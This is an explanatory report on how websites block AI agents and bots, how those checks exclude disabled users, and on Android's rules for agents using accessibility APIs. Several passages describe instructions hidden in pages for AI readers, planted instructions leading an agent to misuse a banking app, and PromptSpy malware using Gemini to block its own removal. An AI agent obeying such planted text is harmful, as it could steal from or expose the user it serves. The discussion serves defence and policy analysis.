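| Text drawn as pixels | Screen reader users | Certain if the text has no alternative |
| Hidden instructions to AI systems | Screen reader users who hear them | Plausible |

### Why do sites block agents?

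Automated visitors can do damage on a scale that people can't. Mozilla (2026) cites comment spam, floods of requests that overwhelm a server, and programs that try stolen passwords on thousands of accounts. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) adds fake accounts and advertising fraud. It also points out that a publisher can't tell whether an AI system has fetched an article to answer one person's question or to train a model for a million users. Either way, the publisher pays to serve the page and may earn nothing from its advertisements.

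Some website owners would welcome an agent that shops for a customer. But according to Mozilla, they have no reliable way to tell it from an abusive agent, so they block both.

Cloudflare's figures show how common checks for bots have become. Bacevicius, Foppa and Elmore report in *The most-seen UI on the Internet* that the company's verification widget and challenge pages appeared 2.14 billion times a day in 2023 and 7.67 billion times a day by early 2026. Cloudflare sells protection against bots, so it benefits when website owners worry about them.

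### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a task meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as typing distorted letters or picking out photographs of buses. A screen reader can't read the letters in the picture, and the site can't put them in the alternative text because a bot would read them too. Many sites therefore offer an audio version, in which the visitor types digits spoken over background noise.

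Audio CAPTCHAs are a poor substitute for visual ones. *Gotta CAPTCHA 'Em All* (2021), a survey of CAPTCHA research, cites a test by Sauer and colleagues in which six blind people completed only 46% of the tasks. The test used an early version of reCAPTCHA (now a Google service) that played eight digits over voices speaking backwards and allowed one mistake. The sample was tiny and Google has since replaced that version, so the figure can't be applied to current CAPTCHAs.

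A newer paper, *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026), covers milder impairments in a comparison of reCAPTCHA with its own proposed check, which uses thermal images. People who normally wear glasses got 71% of their reCAPTCHA attempts right with their glasses on and 48% without them. This suggests that even a moderate loss of vision makes reCAPTCHA's pictures much harder, though it doesn't measure how a blind person would do.

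W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021) explains why audio CAPTCHAs are difficult to use. A sighted person can look at a picture for as long as necessary, but an audio clip keeps playing, and many players have no pause or rewind. The user's screen reader may also talk over the digits. Deaf-blind people can use neither the visual nor the audio version, and few audio CAPTCHAs exist in languages other than English.

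The document also describes people being locked out of a service that had once worked for them. Version 2 of reCAPTCHA usually showed only a checkbox, "I'm not a robot", which many people could tick with assistive technology. Later, some keyboard users got a picture test instead. When they asked for the audio version, reCAPTCHA refused some of them, with a message that their computer or network "may be sending automated queries". W3C's trials on Google's test page mostly succeeded, so the fault did not affect everyone. W3C does not say how many people it affected.

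That text, a December 2021 draft that updates a 2019 note, is still W3C's latest version. In Sajka (2025), an email to colleagues, one of its editors wrote that the group still regarded it as an active project but had made no recent edits because it had no one who could update the technical sections.

CAPTCHAs have become much less effective against bots. By 2021, researchers had used Google's own speech recognition to beat its audio CAPTCHA 90% of the time. Mozilla now says that bots solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people do. A site that relies on a hard CAPTCHA may therefore let in a capable agent while blocking a blind customer.

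Newer checks often don't involve a puzzle. Cloudflare's Turnstile widget tries to verify the browser in the background and sometimes shows a checkbox for the visitor to tick. Bacevicius and colleagues redesigned it, aiming to meet WCAG 2.2 at level AAA, and replaced 10-pixel text and confusing error messages. They tested the new design with eight people in eight countries but don't report whether any used a screen reader. An accessible checkbox also doesn't help someone the background check has already classified as a bot.

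### Scoring how people move and type

Background checks increasingly depend on behaviour. Cloudflare released a system called Precursor in July 2026, and InfoQ's *Cloudflare's Precursor Detects Bots and AI Agents Through Continuous Behavioral Analysis* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon also use behavioural signals in their bot detection. Elmore and Wolters, in *Introducing Precursor*, describe how Cloudflare's version works:

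1. Cloudflare adds a script to each page as it passes through the company's network.
2. The script records pointer movements, the rhythm of typing, changes of keyboard focus, and whether the page is in view. It doesn't record which keys the visitor presses.
3. Cloudflare's servers compare these signals with each other over the whole visit.
4. The result changes the visitor's bot score, which the site can use to decide whether to block or challenge them.

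According to Elmore and Wolters, people move the cursor in arcs because the wrist pivots, with slight shaking and a pause between seeing a checkbox and clicking it. Simple bots move it in straight lines or mathematically perfect curves.

Many disabled people would produce other patterns. When a screen reader presses a button through the accessibility API, the page may receive a click with no mouse movement before it. Eye trackers and voice control can make the pointer jump straight to its target. One of Precursor's example checks is whether keyboard events occur only when a text field has focus, but people who navigate by keyboard constantly press Tab, the arrow keys and the space bar outside text fields.

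This only shows how such a system could go wrong. Cloudflare may have trained Precursor to recognise these patterns, and its April post lists visually impaired people among those whose browsing doesn't match older assumptions about human visitors. But Elmore and Wolters don't mention assistive technology or give error rates for people who use it.

A detector with a low average error rate could still block many assistive-technology users. *FP-Inconsistent* (2024) tested a detector that looks for contradictions in what a browser reports about itself, such as a phone with the features of a desktop computer. It correctly cleared 96.84% of 2,206 requests from university students. The paper suggests that the other 70 or so came from students experimenting with tools that disguise their browser. But if screen reader users made up 2% of a site's visitors, a detector could block all of them and still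 clear the other 98%.

A site that runs a detection script doesn't necessarily block anyone. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) notes that earlier surveys counted scripts without checking what the sites did with the results. It also cites a test in which traffic from 20 commercial bot services evaded detection about half the time. Operators of such services can adjust their software after each failure, but someone who can't hold a mouse can't switch to another way of navigating the page.

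Researchers could start to measure the harm by running the existing recordings in the A11y-CUA dataset through a detector to see whether it mistakes the blind and low-vision participants for the AI agents. The recordings would be less useful for studying hand tremor, because the software logged the mouse position only about twice a second. A proper test would also need people who use switches, eye trackers or voice control.

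For a person who gets a low score, the consequences depend on the site. Cloudflare's product documentation, *Precursor* (2026), describes a default mode that works in the background and a stricter one that may show a challenge before the visitor can continue. In either mode, Cloudflare can challenge a visitor again mid-visit. Refreshing the page doesn't clear the score, which stops bots from starting over but would also prevent a wrongly flagged person from doing so.

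### Hidden links and form fields

A trap, or honeypot, is a link or form field that sighted people never see. If a visitor follows the link or fills in the field, the site assumes the visitor is a bot. W3C recommends considering traps because most people never notice them and don't have to solve a puzzle.

Whether a trap catches screen reader users depends on how the developer hides it. A field that is merely off the screen stays in the accessibility tree, so a blind person may fill it in and have the form rejected without explanation. This version is safer:

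```html
<div aria-hidden="true" style="position:absolute; left:-9999px">
  <label for="site">Website</label>
  <input id="site" name="site" tabindex="-1" autocomplete="off">
</div>
```

The `aria-hidden` attribute removes the field from the accessibility tree, and `tabindex="-1"` keeps the Tab key from reaching it. The last attribute is meant to stop the browser from filling in the field automatically, because autofill would make an innocent visitor look like a bot. Simple bots that read the HTML can still find the field.

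A trap that has been removed from the accessibility tree won't catch an agent that reads only the tree. To catch that agent, the developer would have to put the trap back in the tree, where screen reader users would encounter it too. A warning would protect those users. For example, W3C describes a field on Hilton's sign-in page with a label saying that it is for robots only and should be left blank. But a language model can read the warning too, and without the warning, the trap could catch blind people.

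### Scrambled markup and text drawn as pixels

Some sites try to make their pages hard for software to read. Their methods differ greatly in how much they harm people:

- **Random class names** break scrapers that look for, say, an element with the class `price`. They don't affect screen readers, because class names aren't in the accessibility tree.
- **Shuffled source order** puts the HTML in a confusing sequence and uses a style sheet to restore the order on screen. A screen reader usually follows the source, so its user hears the shuffled version.
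- **Substituted letters** rely on a special font. The HTML might contain "Xqke", which the font displays as "Coat". A screen reader gets the letters in the HTML and reads out nonsense.
- **Text drawn as pixels**, in an image or on a canvas, gives a screen reader nothing to read. Adding a text alternative would fix this, but would also hand the text to any bot.

For the last three, the harm to blind readers follows directly from how browsers build the tree. The number of people affected is much less clear. Khodayari and colleagues describe disguising page content from agents as a recent idea that few sites have adopted.

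These methods also fail to stop agents that work from screenshots, which see the page in its proper order, with the right letters. The strongest models in the OS-Omni tests completed most of their web tasks from screenshots alone, so pixel text would probably be a greater obstacle to a blind person than to one of those models. Pixel text could still be worthwhile against scrapers that download millions of pages and whose operators can't afford to run an image model on each.

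### Instructions addressed to AI systems

Other owners change nothing on the page except to add a message telling AI systems to go away, return an error or identify themselves. As the earlier counts showed, the public web has thousands of these messages, but models seldom obey them.

More than half of the instructions to AI agents written by site operators (5,408 of 9,731) are in HTTP headers, where no screen reader user would come across them. But most ways of hiding text in the page itself leave it in the accessibility tree, where a screen reader can find it. Usually the result would be a puzzling interruption, such as a request for random numbers read aloud in the middle of an article.

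A message meant to expose bots could do more damage. Suppose a job advertisement contains invisible text asking applicants to include the word "lighthouse". A blind applicant hears it along with the other requirements, has no reason to think it is a trap, and complies. The employer then rejects the application as machine-written. Employers could avoid this by keeping the text out of the accessibility tree, as with the form field above.

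### Could sites simply exempt assistive technology?

To exempt screen reader users, a site would first have to know who they are. W3C's *Web Platform Design Principles* (2023) tells designers of browser features not to make this possible without the user's consent, because a site that detects assistive technology can deny or restrict its users' access, and because the information could reach people or governments who wish those users harm. W3C applies this even to well-meant features. The designers of one proposed accessibility interface removed a set of events because those events would have revealed that a visitor was using assistive technology.

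Well-meaning developers can also make service worse for disabled visitors. *Disability and privacy*, published by Fable, a company that runs accessibility tests with disabled people, warns that developers who can detect disabled visitors may send them to a separate version of the site without telling them. Site owners tend to neglect such versions.

Asking for consent would solve part of the privacy problem, but it would not keep bots out. If ticking a box marked "I use a screen reader" let visitors skip the check, bots would tick it too. A site could instead look for signs of a real screen reader, such as a visitor who moves by heading and never uses the mouse, but an agent could learn to imitate them. The remaining option is to require proof of disability from an authority. W3C says that disabled people and their organisations usually oppose registers of this kind because of the stigma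 and loss of privacy.

Behavioural scoring can raise a similar problem. A system that records focus changes and the absence of a mouse may hold enough information to infer that someone uses a screen reader, even if nobody designed it to. Elmore and Wolters say that Cloudflare evaluates the signals in aggregate, doesn't show them to site owners, and doesn't tie them to accounts or lasting profiles. These limits reduce the risk, but visitors have to trust Cloudflare to stick to them.

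### What does accessibility law require?

Neither US nor EU law forbids sites to block bots. The question is whether the blocking also excludes disabled customers.

In the European Union, the European Accessibility Act has applied since June 28, 2025 to many consumer services, including online shops and banking. It requires an online shop's identification, security and payment functions, as well as its pages, to be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. A shop that makes every customer pass a picture test before paying would have trouble meeting this requirement. The Act exempts service providers with fewer than ten employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million, and it allows a defence of disproportionate burden.

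In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 prohibits discrimination by businesses open to the public. It doesn't mention websites, and courts disagree about whether it covers businesses that exist only online. In 2024 the Department of Justice adopted WCAG 2.1 at level AA as the standard for state and local governments' websites, which doesn't apply to private companies. A private site's duty to provide an accessible CAPTCHA therefore depends largely on lawsuits and settlements.

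WCAG exempts CAPTCHAs only from having alternative text that reveals the answer. The text must still say what the picture is for, and the site must offer a version that uses a different sense. W3C stresses that every other WCAG rule still applies. Under a rule added in WCAG 2.2, a site can't make people solve a puzzle or transcribe characters to log in unless it offers another way in or some help. At level AA, the new rule still lets sites require a test at login that asks people to recognise objects in pictures, but the older rule on CAPTCHAs means they must also offer a non-visual alternative.

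It is less clear whether a site must admit an agent that a blind customer relies on. The European Act's definition of assistive technology includes software that substitutes for or improves a disabled person's functional capabilities, and an agent could fit that. But the Act doesn't explicitly require sites to accept every such tool. An owner could argue that the site already works with a screen reader, though that argument would be weak if the checkout didn't work with one.

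### What could sites do instead?

**Rate limits** restrict how much each visitor, human or software, can do in a given time. They suit the problem because most of the harm Mozilla describes comes from volume. They are also unlikely to catch screen reader users, who generally take longer over each task. W3C suggests similar limits for new accounts, such as three ticket searches a day.

Rate limits require a site to decide what counts as one visitor, which is difficult. Sites often use the network address, but a whole office or the customers of a VPN may share one. Cloudflare describes allowing such an address perhaps ten times the usual number of requests, which is a guess at how many people share it. Attackers can spread their requests over thousands of addresses. Rate limits also don't stop an agent that makes a single fraudulent purchase.

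**Signed agent identity** lets an agent's operator prove where a request came from. In Web Bot Auth, a system that Cloudflare describes, the operator signs each request with a private key, and the site checks the signature with the matching public key. OpenAI, Google, Amazon's cloud business and Cloudflare already sign requests from their platforms. A site can then admit an agent it trusts without judging how the agent moves the mouse, and can complain to the operator if something goes wrong.

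A signature identifies the operator but doesn't show what the agent intends to do or whether an attacker has misled it. Malicious bots won't sign, so sites still need another way to handle unsigned visitors, who include people with unusual browsing patterns. Signatures also make it easy for sites to refuse every agent, including one working for a blind customer. They suit companies that run agents on their own servers better than people who run a small program on their own computer and may not want each visit to identify them.

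**Privacy-preserving tokens** try to make rate limits work without revealing who the visitor is. Mozilla, Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team and others began sketching a system called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) in May 2026. For a customer with a paid email account, it would work roughly like this:

1. The email provider gives her browser some tokens, which vouch for her because a paid account is costly to fake in bulk.
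2. When she visits a shop, her browser trades one token for a credential from that shop. The shop learns that a company it trusts has vouched for her, but not which company.
3. The credential contains a hidden counter. The shop can check that it is high enough, then raise it after good behaviour or lower it after abuse, without learning the total or recognising her on her next visit.
4. If she sends an agent, it can carry her credential and share her allowance.

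Nothing in this process depends on sight, hearing or hand movements, which is its advantage for disabled people. But PACT is still a design, and Mozilla says it needs rigorous privacy and security analysis. Visitors nobody has vouched for would have to fall back on a CAPTCHA or an account, so people who couldn't open accounts because the sign-up forms were inaccessible could face the most tests. Because the shop can't see which company vouched for a customer, it has to start everyone at the level it would give customers vouched for by the least reliable company. The customer also shares an allowance with her agent, so she may lose access herself if a planted instruction makes the agent misbehave.

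Tokens can also become a new barrier. Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, already let many people skip CAPTCHAs, but Mozilla objects that they depend on hardware and software that the manufacturer controls. Cloudflare acknowledges that websites could later use a system that proves one fact about a visitor to require proof of others, such as owning a recent device or having an account with a particular company. Such requirements could exclude people who use older computers or less common software, including some assistive technology.

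**Limits on sensitive actions** leave most of a site open and check visitors only where abuse would be especially harmful, such as when they change a password or make a payment. Cloudflare's documentation explains how to restrict Precursor's strict mode to a checkout page. People face far fewer checks this way, but failing one at checkout is worse for them because they have already spent time filling a basket.

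The check therefore has to offer a real choice of methods. Codes sent only by text message exclude people without an accessible phone that can receive them, and voice calls exclude deaf people. W3C describes a conference service that phones users and tells them to press 1. Blind smartphone users have to find the key by listening to their phone's synthetic voice while the service keeps talking over it.

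For a typical shop, the least harmful combination is to rate-limit ordinary browsing, accept signatures from agents that offer them, and ask customers to confirm by a method they choose before payment. Scrapers that stay under the limit would still get through. The shop would also need a contact page that isn't behind the same check, so that people who fail it can reach a human.

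## Should operating systems let agents use accessibility APIs?

Operating systems, like websites, can block agents. A phone agent that orders a taxi has to read other apps' screens and press their buttons. On Android, an app can do this by registering as an accessibility service, a background program that the user switches on in the settings. Since January 2026, Google Play, Android's main app store, has allowed AI agents to use this method only if their main purpose is to help disabled people.

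### What can an accessibility service do?

Android normally isolates apps from each other, so a game can't read a message in a banking app. But an accessibility service can read the accessibility tree of whichever app is open, detect changes, and tap, swipe and type for the user. Assistive technology needs this much power. A blind person uses a screen reader for passwords and bank transfers as well as for the news, and someone who controls a phone with a single switch needs software that can press any button in any app.

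Thieves can use the same power. Rahman (2026), in *Android 14 security feature aims to block malware from stealing 2FA codes*, gives the examples of copying a login code from an authenticator app and pressing the button that sends money in a banking app. *AccessiLeaks*, a study of Android apps, found that switching on an accessibility service left 72% of leading finance apps and 80% of leading social media apps open to eavesdropping, which could reveal logins and passwords.

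As early as 2014, Jang, Song and colleagues showed in *A11y Attacks* how accessibility features create security holes in operating systems. MIT Technology Review's *Computers Could Talk Themselves into Giving Up Secrets* (2014) reports 12 attacks in their paper, across Android, iOS, Windows and Ubuntu Linux. In one, malware ran commands through Windows Speech Recognition, which lets people control a computer by voice.

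In February 2026 the security company ESET (2026) reported PromptSpy, the first known Android malware to use generative AI while it runs. Its main purpose is to give criminals remote control of the phone. According to WeLiveSecurity's *PromptSpy ushers in the era of Android threats using GenAI*, PromptSpy abuses the accessibility service to block its own removal with invisible overlays. It also uses Google's Gemini model to work out, from the current screen, the steps needed to stay pinned in the list of recent apps. These steps differ between phones, so using Gemini saves the criminals from writing a script for each one.

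### What does Google Play's rule forbid?

Google first tried to restrict the API in 2017. PhoneArena's *Google to remove apps that use Accessibility Services* names the password manager LastPass and the automation app Tasker among the apps that used it for purposes other than accessibility. Developers objected and Google backed down, according to XDA Developers' *Google is trying to limit what apps can use an Accessibility Service*. In 2021 Google instead began requiring a declaration from developers and clear consent from users.

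Google's current rule, in *Use of the AccessibilityService API*, prohibits any use that lets an app "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". Google announced the rule on October 30, 2025, and it took effect on January 28, 2026. Apps may still follow a fixed script written by a person, such as "if X happens, do Y". Verified accessibility tools are exempt if the autonomous function serves their core purpose of assisting disabled people. The table applies the rule to some examples.

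| App | Does the rule allow it? |
|---|---|
| Screen reader that reads messages aloud | Yes |
| Agent for blind people that plans and carries out tasks | Yes, if Google accepts it as an accessibility tool |
| Automation app that silences the phone at a set time | Yes, with disclosure and consent |
| General assistant that works out how to order a taxi | No |
| The same assistant, used by someone who can't touch the screen | No |

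The last row follows from Google's example of a voice-activated assistant for the general public, which does not qualify even if it sometimes helps people with motor impairments.

Google seems to mean the ban to cover any agent that plans its own steps, since it contrasts the banned behaviour with static scripts. Read very literally, though, the wording would allow an agent that acts only on request, because such an agent arguably doesn't "initiate" anything. An app that replays a user's recorded taps and uses a model only to find a button that has moved is harder to classify.

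### Does the rule stop the right apps?

Google's *Preview* of the change gives three reasons for it: autonomous apps can change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls, and act without the user's knowledge or consent. The policy already forbids apps from using the API for these purposes, no matter how they plan their actions. The new rule therefore matters most for agents that do none of these things and have the user's consent.

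A better argument for the ban is that a reviewer can read a fixed script and know what it will do, but can't predict every action of a model. A legitimate agent could also steal from its user if it followed a planted instruction like those that Deivasigamani and colleagues tested on Android. With accessibility access, it could go from reading a malicious message to using a banking app without asking for any further permission.

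The rule does much less to stop deliberate malware. PromptSpy already does what the rule forbids, and criminals can lie to Google or distribute their apps outside its store. The rule mostly burdens honest developers of general agents and disabled people who would rather use a mainstream agent. The man with very low vision in Colazzo and Anzillotti's study, for example, used Comet, a browser for the general public. An equivalent Android assistant from Google Play couldn't use the accessibility API to operate his other apps. A specialised agent such as OLLA, the prototype for screen reader users, would have a good case for an exemption, but a small developer may struggle to match the big companies' products.

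### How does an app prove that it is an accessibility tool?

The developer sets a flag named `isAccessibilityTool` in the app and fills in a form, providing one core feature that needs the API, the types of disability the app serves, its intended users, and a short video of the app in use. Google says the app's store description should make its purpose obvious. None of the published questions are about whether disabled people have tested the app or whether it works well for them.

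Google exempts accessibility tools from the prominent disclosure and consent request that other apps must show. The exemption makes sense for a screen reader, whose user expects it to read the screen, but less sense for an agent that sends the screen's contents to a company's servers. The agent must still follow Google's general rules on user data, but an automation app with a fixed script must warn its users more prominently.

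The flag also lets a service read screens that other services can't. Google's *Enhancing Android Security* describes an Android 16 setting, `accessibilityDataSensitive`, that lets developers mark a password field or a payment page. Android then blocks any accessibility service without the flag from reading or pressing anything there. Revolut, a banking app, welcomed the setting because it could gradually replace the company's own protection against accessibility malware. An agent with the flag can still read the marked screens, so a planted instruction could do more damage through it than through an app without the flag.

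Rahman tested a similar setting in Android 14 by building an imitation authenticator app. The setting hid the login code from an accessibility service, but Android's usual protection against screenshots did not.

This defence depends on apps setting the flag truthfully. Rahman points out that malware from outside Google Play could set it falsely. Google says that its store rejects apps that do this and that Play Protect, its malware scanner, blocks them on users' phones. Since Android 13, the system has also made it harder to switch on the accessibility service of an app downloaded from the web. But at least before Android 14, users could lift this restriction from a menu, and a malicious installer could avoid triggering it by imitating an app store.

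Advanced Protection Mode, an optional setting for stronger security, goes further. In a test version of Android 17, it revoked accessibility access from every app without the flag, including ordinary launchers and automation apps, according to Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps*.

Huang, Backes and Bugiel, in *A11y and Privacy don't have to be mutually exclusive*, object that the defences available at the time forced apps to choose between protecting themselves and fully including disabled users. They propose an extension to Android that would limit misuse while keeping the functions that assistive apps need. In principle, a system could control what a service does with the text it reads, for example by letting a screen reader speak a password but not send it over the internet. This would be less useful for agents, because many send the screen to a model on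 a remote server.

### What do phone makers' own agents use?

Gemini, Google's assistant, has other ways to operate apps. One is Computer Control, which Google's *Android Computer Control* offers to assistants that the phone's maker has preloaded. It works as follows:

1. The assistant requests a session with up to six apps. Android allows only one session at a time.
2. Android asks the user for permission to automate those apps.
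3. The apps run on a virtual display in the background. The assistant takes screenshots of them and simulates taps, swipes and typing.
4. The assistant can hand control to the user, for example to confirm a payment, or the user can take over.

The other route is AppFunctions, in which an app's developer declares actions that an agent can call directly, without having to find or press buttons. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* gives the example of a user who wants to add the ingredients from an emailed recipe to a shopping list. The agent calls the email app's search function, picks out the ingredients, and calls the list app's function for adding items.

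| | Accessibility service | Computer Control | AppFunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent reads | The accessibility tree, mainly | Screenshots | Function descriptions and results |
| What it can reach | Nearly every app | Apps approved for the session | Actions the developer offers |
| Which agents may use it | Verified accessibility tools | Assistants preloaded by the phone's maker | Authorised system assistants, for other apps' functions |

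Computer Control is narrower than accessibility access, which covers nearly every app for as long as the service is on. Computer Control relies on screenshots, so better labels in an Android app may not help Gemini when it uses this method.

Google's *The Intelligent OS* announced an early version for Gemini in February 2026, on Samsung's Galaxy S26 and some Pixel 10 phones. This version covered selected food delivery, grocery and taxi apps in the United States and South Korea. Users could watch a live view, and Google designed Gemini to alert them before a purchase. The guide to Computer Control doesn't explain how a screen reader user would follow what happens on the virtual display.

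Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* tells app makers that they are "fully in control" with AppFunctions, whereas the preloaded assistant is in control with Computer Control. With AppFunctions, the agent still reads descriptions written by the app's developer, who could use them to mislead it. Google's *Policy Deadlines* lists a rule, due to take effect on April 14, 2027, that prohibits AppFunctions from deceiving or manipulating AI agents.

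An independent assistant downloaded from Google Play can't use any of the three routes in the table to plan and act across other apps. Google gives security reasons for each restriction, but together the restrictions also protect Gemini from competition.

### Will Europe open these interfaces?

On July 16, 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to open 11 Android features to competing AI services under the Digital Markets Act, a law on the power of large technology platforms. The features include screen automation, which Android provides through Computer Control, and the system behind AppFunctions. According to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google must open nearly all 11 by August 1, 2027. The decision doesn't list the accessibility API among them, so rivals would get separate interfaces instead of an exemption from Google Play's rule.

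Google objects to the decision in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, arguing that phone makers help vet the assistants they preload and that outside apps would get powerful permissions without this safeguard. However, the decision lets Google require certification for five sensitive features, including screen automation. Google must publish the final terms by May 1, 2027, and independent bodies will be able to certify apps too.

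Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, raises the opposite concern, that certification leaves Google with too much discretion over its competitors. For example, an assistant may have to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is harder for a regulator to test than whether an interface works. Google may also suspend an assistant when it has consistent evidence of serious harm to users.

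Bologa (2026) argues in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* that regulators should test Google's security claims without assuming they are false just because Google profits from them. Regulators should also examine the safeguards on Google's own assistant. A rival assistant could improve privacy, for instance by processing more data on the phone.

This debate has mostly been about competition. Disability organisations and the developers of independent agents do not appear to have published positions on how Google Play's accessibility rule affects disabled people who use general agents.

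### How do iOS, macOS and Windows differ?

Each system draws the line in a different place:

| System | Can an ordinary app read and operate other apps? | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Android | Yes, as an accessibility service | The user's permission, plus Google Play's rules |
| iOS | Generally no | Apple keeps this access for its own features |
| macOS | Yes | The user's permission in the privacy settings |
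| Windows | Yes, for most desktop programs | No separate permission, but programs with administrator rights have more protection |

Apple's restriction on iOS keeps out much of the malware that affects Android, but it also gives disabled people less choice. A blind iPhone user depends on Apple's screen reader, VoiceOver, because other companies can't build a full replacement. Apps can offer particular actions to Siri, Apple's assistant, through an interface called App Intents, which resembles AppFunctions. MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026) reported that Siri AI would not be available in the European Union when iOS 27 launched, because of the Digital Markets Act's interoperability rules.

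Desktop systems leave more to the user. On macOS, users grant screen readers and agents the same accessibility permission, which allows far more than a single task requires. On Windows, a program can read most other programs' accessibility trees without needing the user's permission.

### A permission made for agents

Google has good reason to steer agents away from accessibility services. An agent that orders groceries needs access to a shopping app for a few minutes, not to the whole phone indefinitely. Computer Control comes closer to that because it limits the agent to a short list of apps, asks for consent and lets the user take over. 9to5Google found a matching setting in a test version of Android, and its default was to ask the user each time. Another test version added a dashboard to track agents, including those from other companies, according to Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2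 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026).

But Google barred independent agents from the broad interface before it opened the narrow ones to them. Until it opens them, the rule limits users' choice more than security requires. A fairer system would set the same conditions for every agent, including the phone maker's own, and have outsiders test each agent against planted instructions.

Assistive technology would still need the accessibility API, because a screen reader has to work with far more than six apps. It could also benefit from the newer interfaces. An app for people who can't touch a screen could call "add to shopping list" directly instead of pressing a series of buttons, but Android currently reserves that permission for system assistants. The European decision provides a separate process for non-AI services to request access, which the makers of such tools may be able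 to use.
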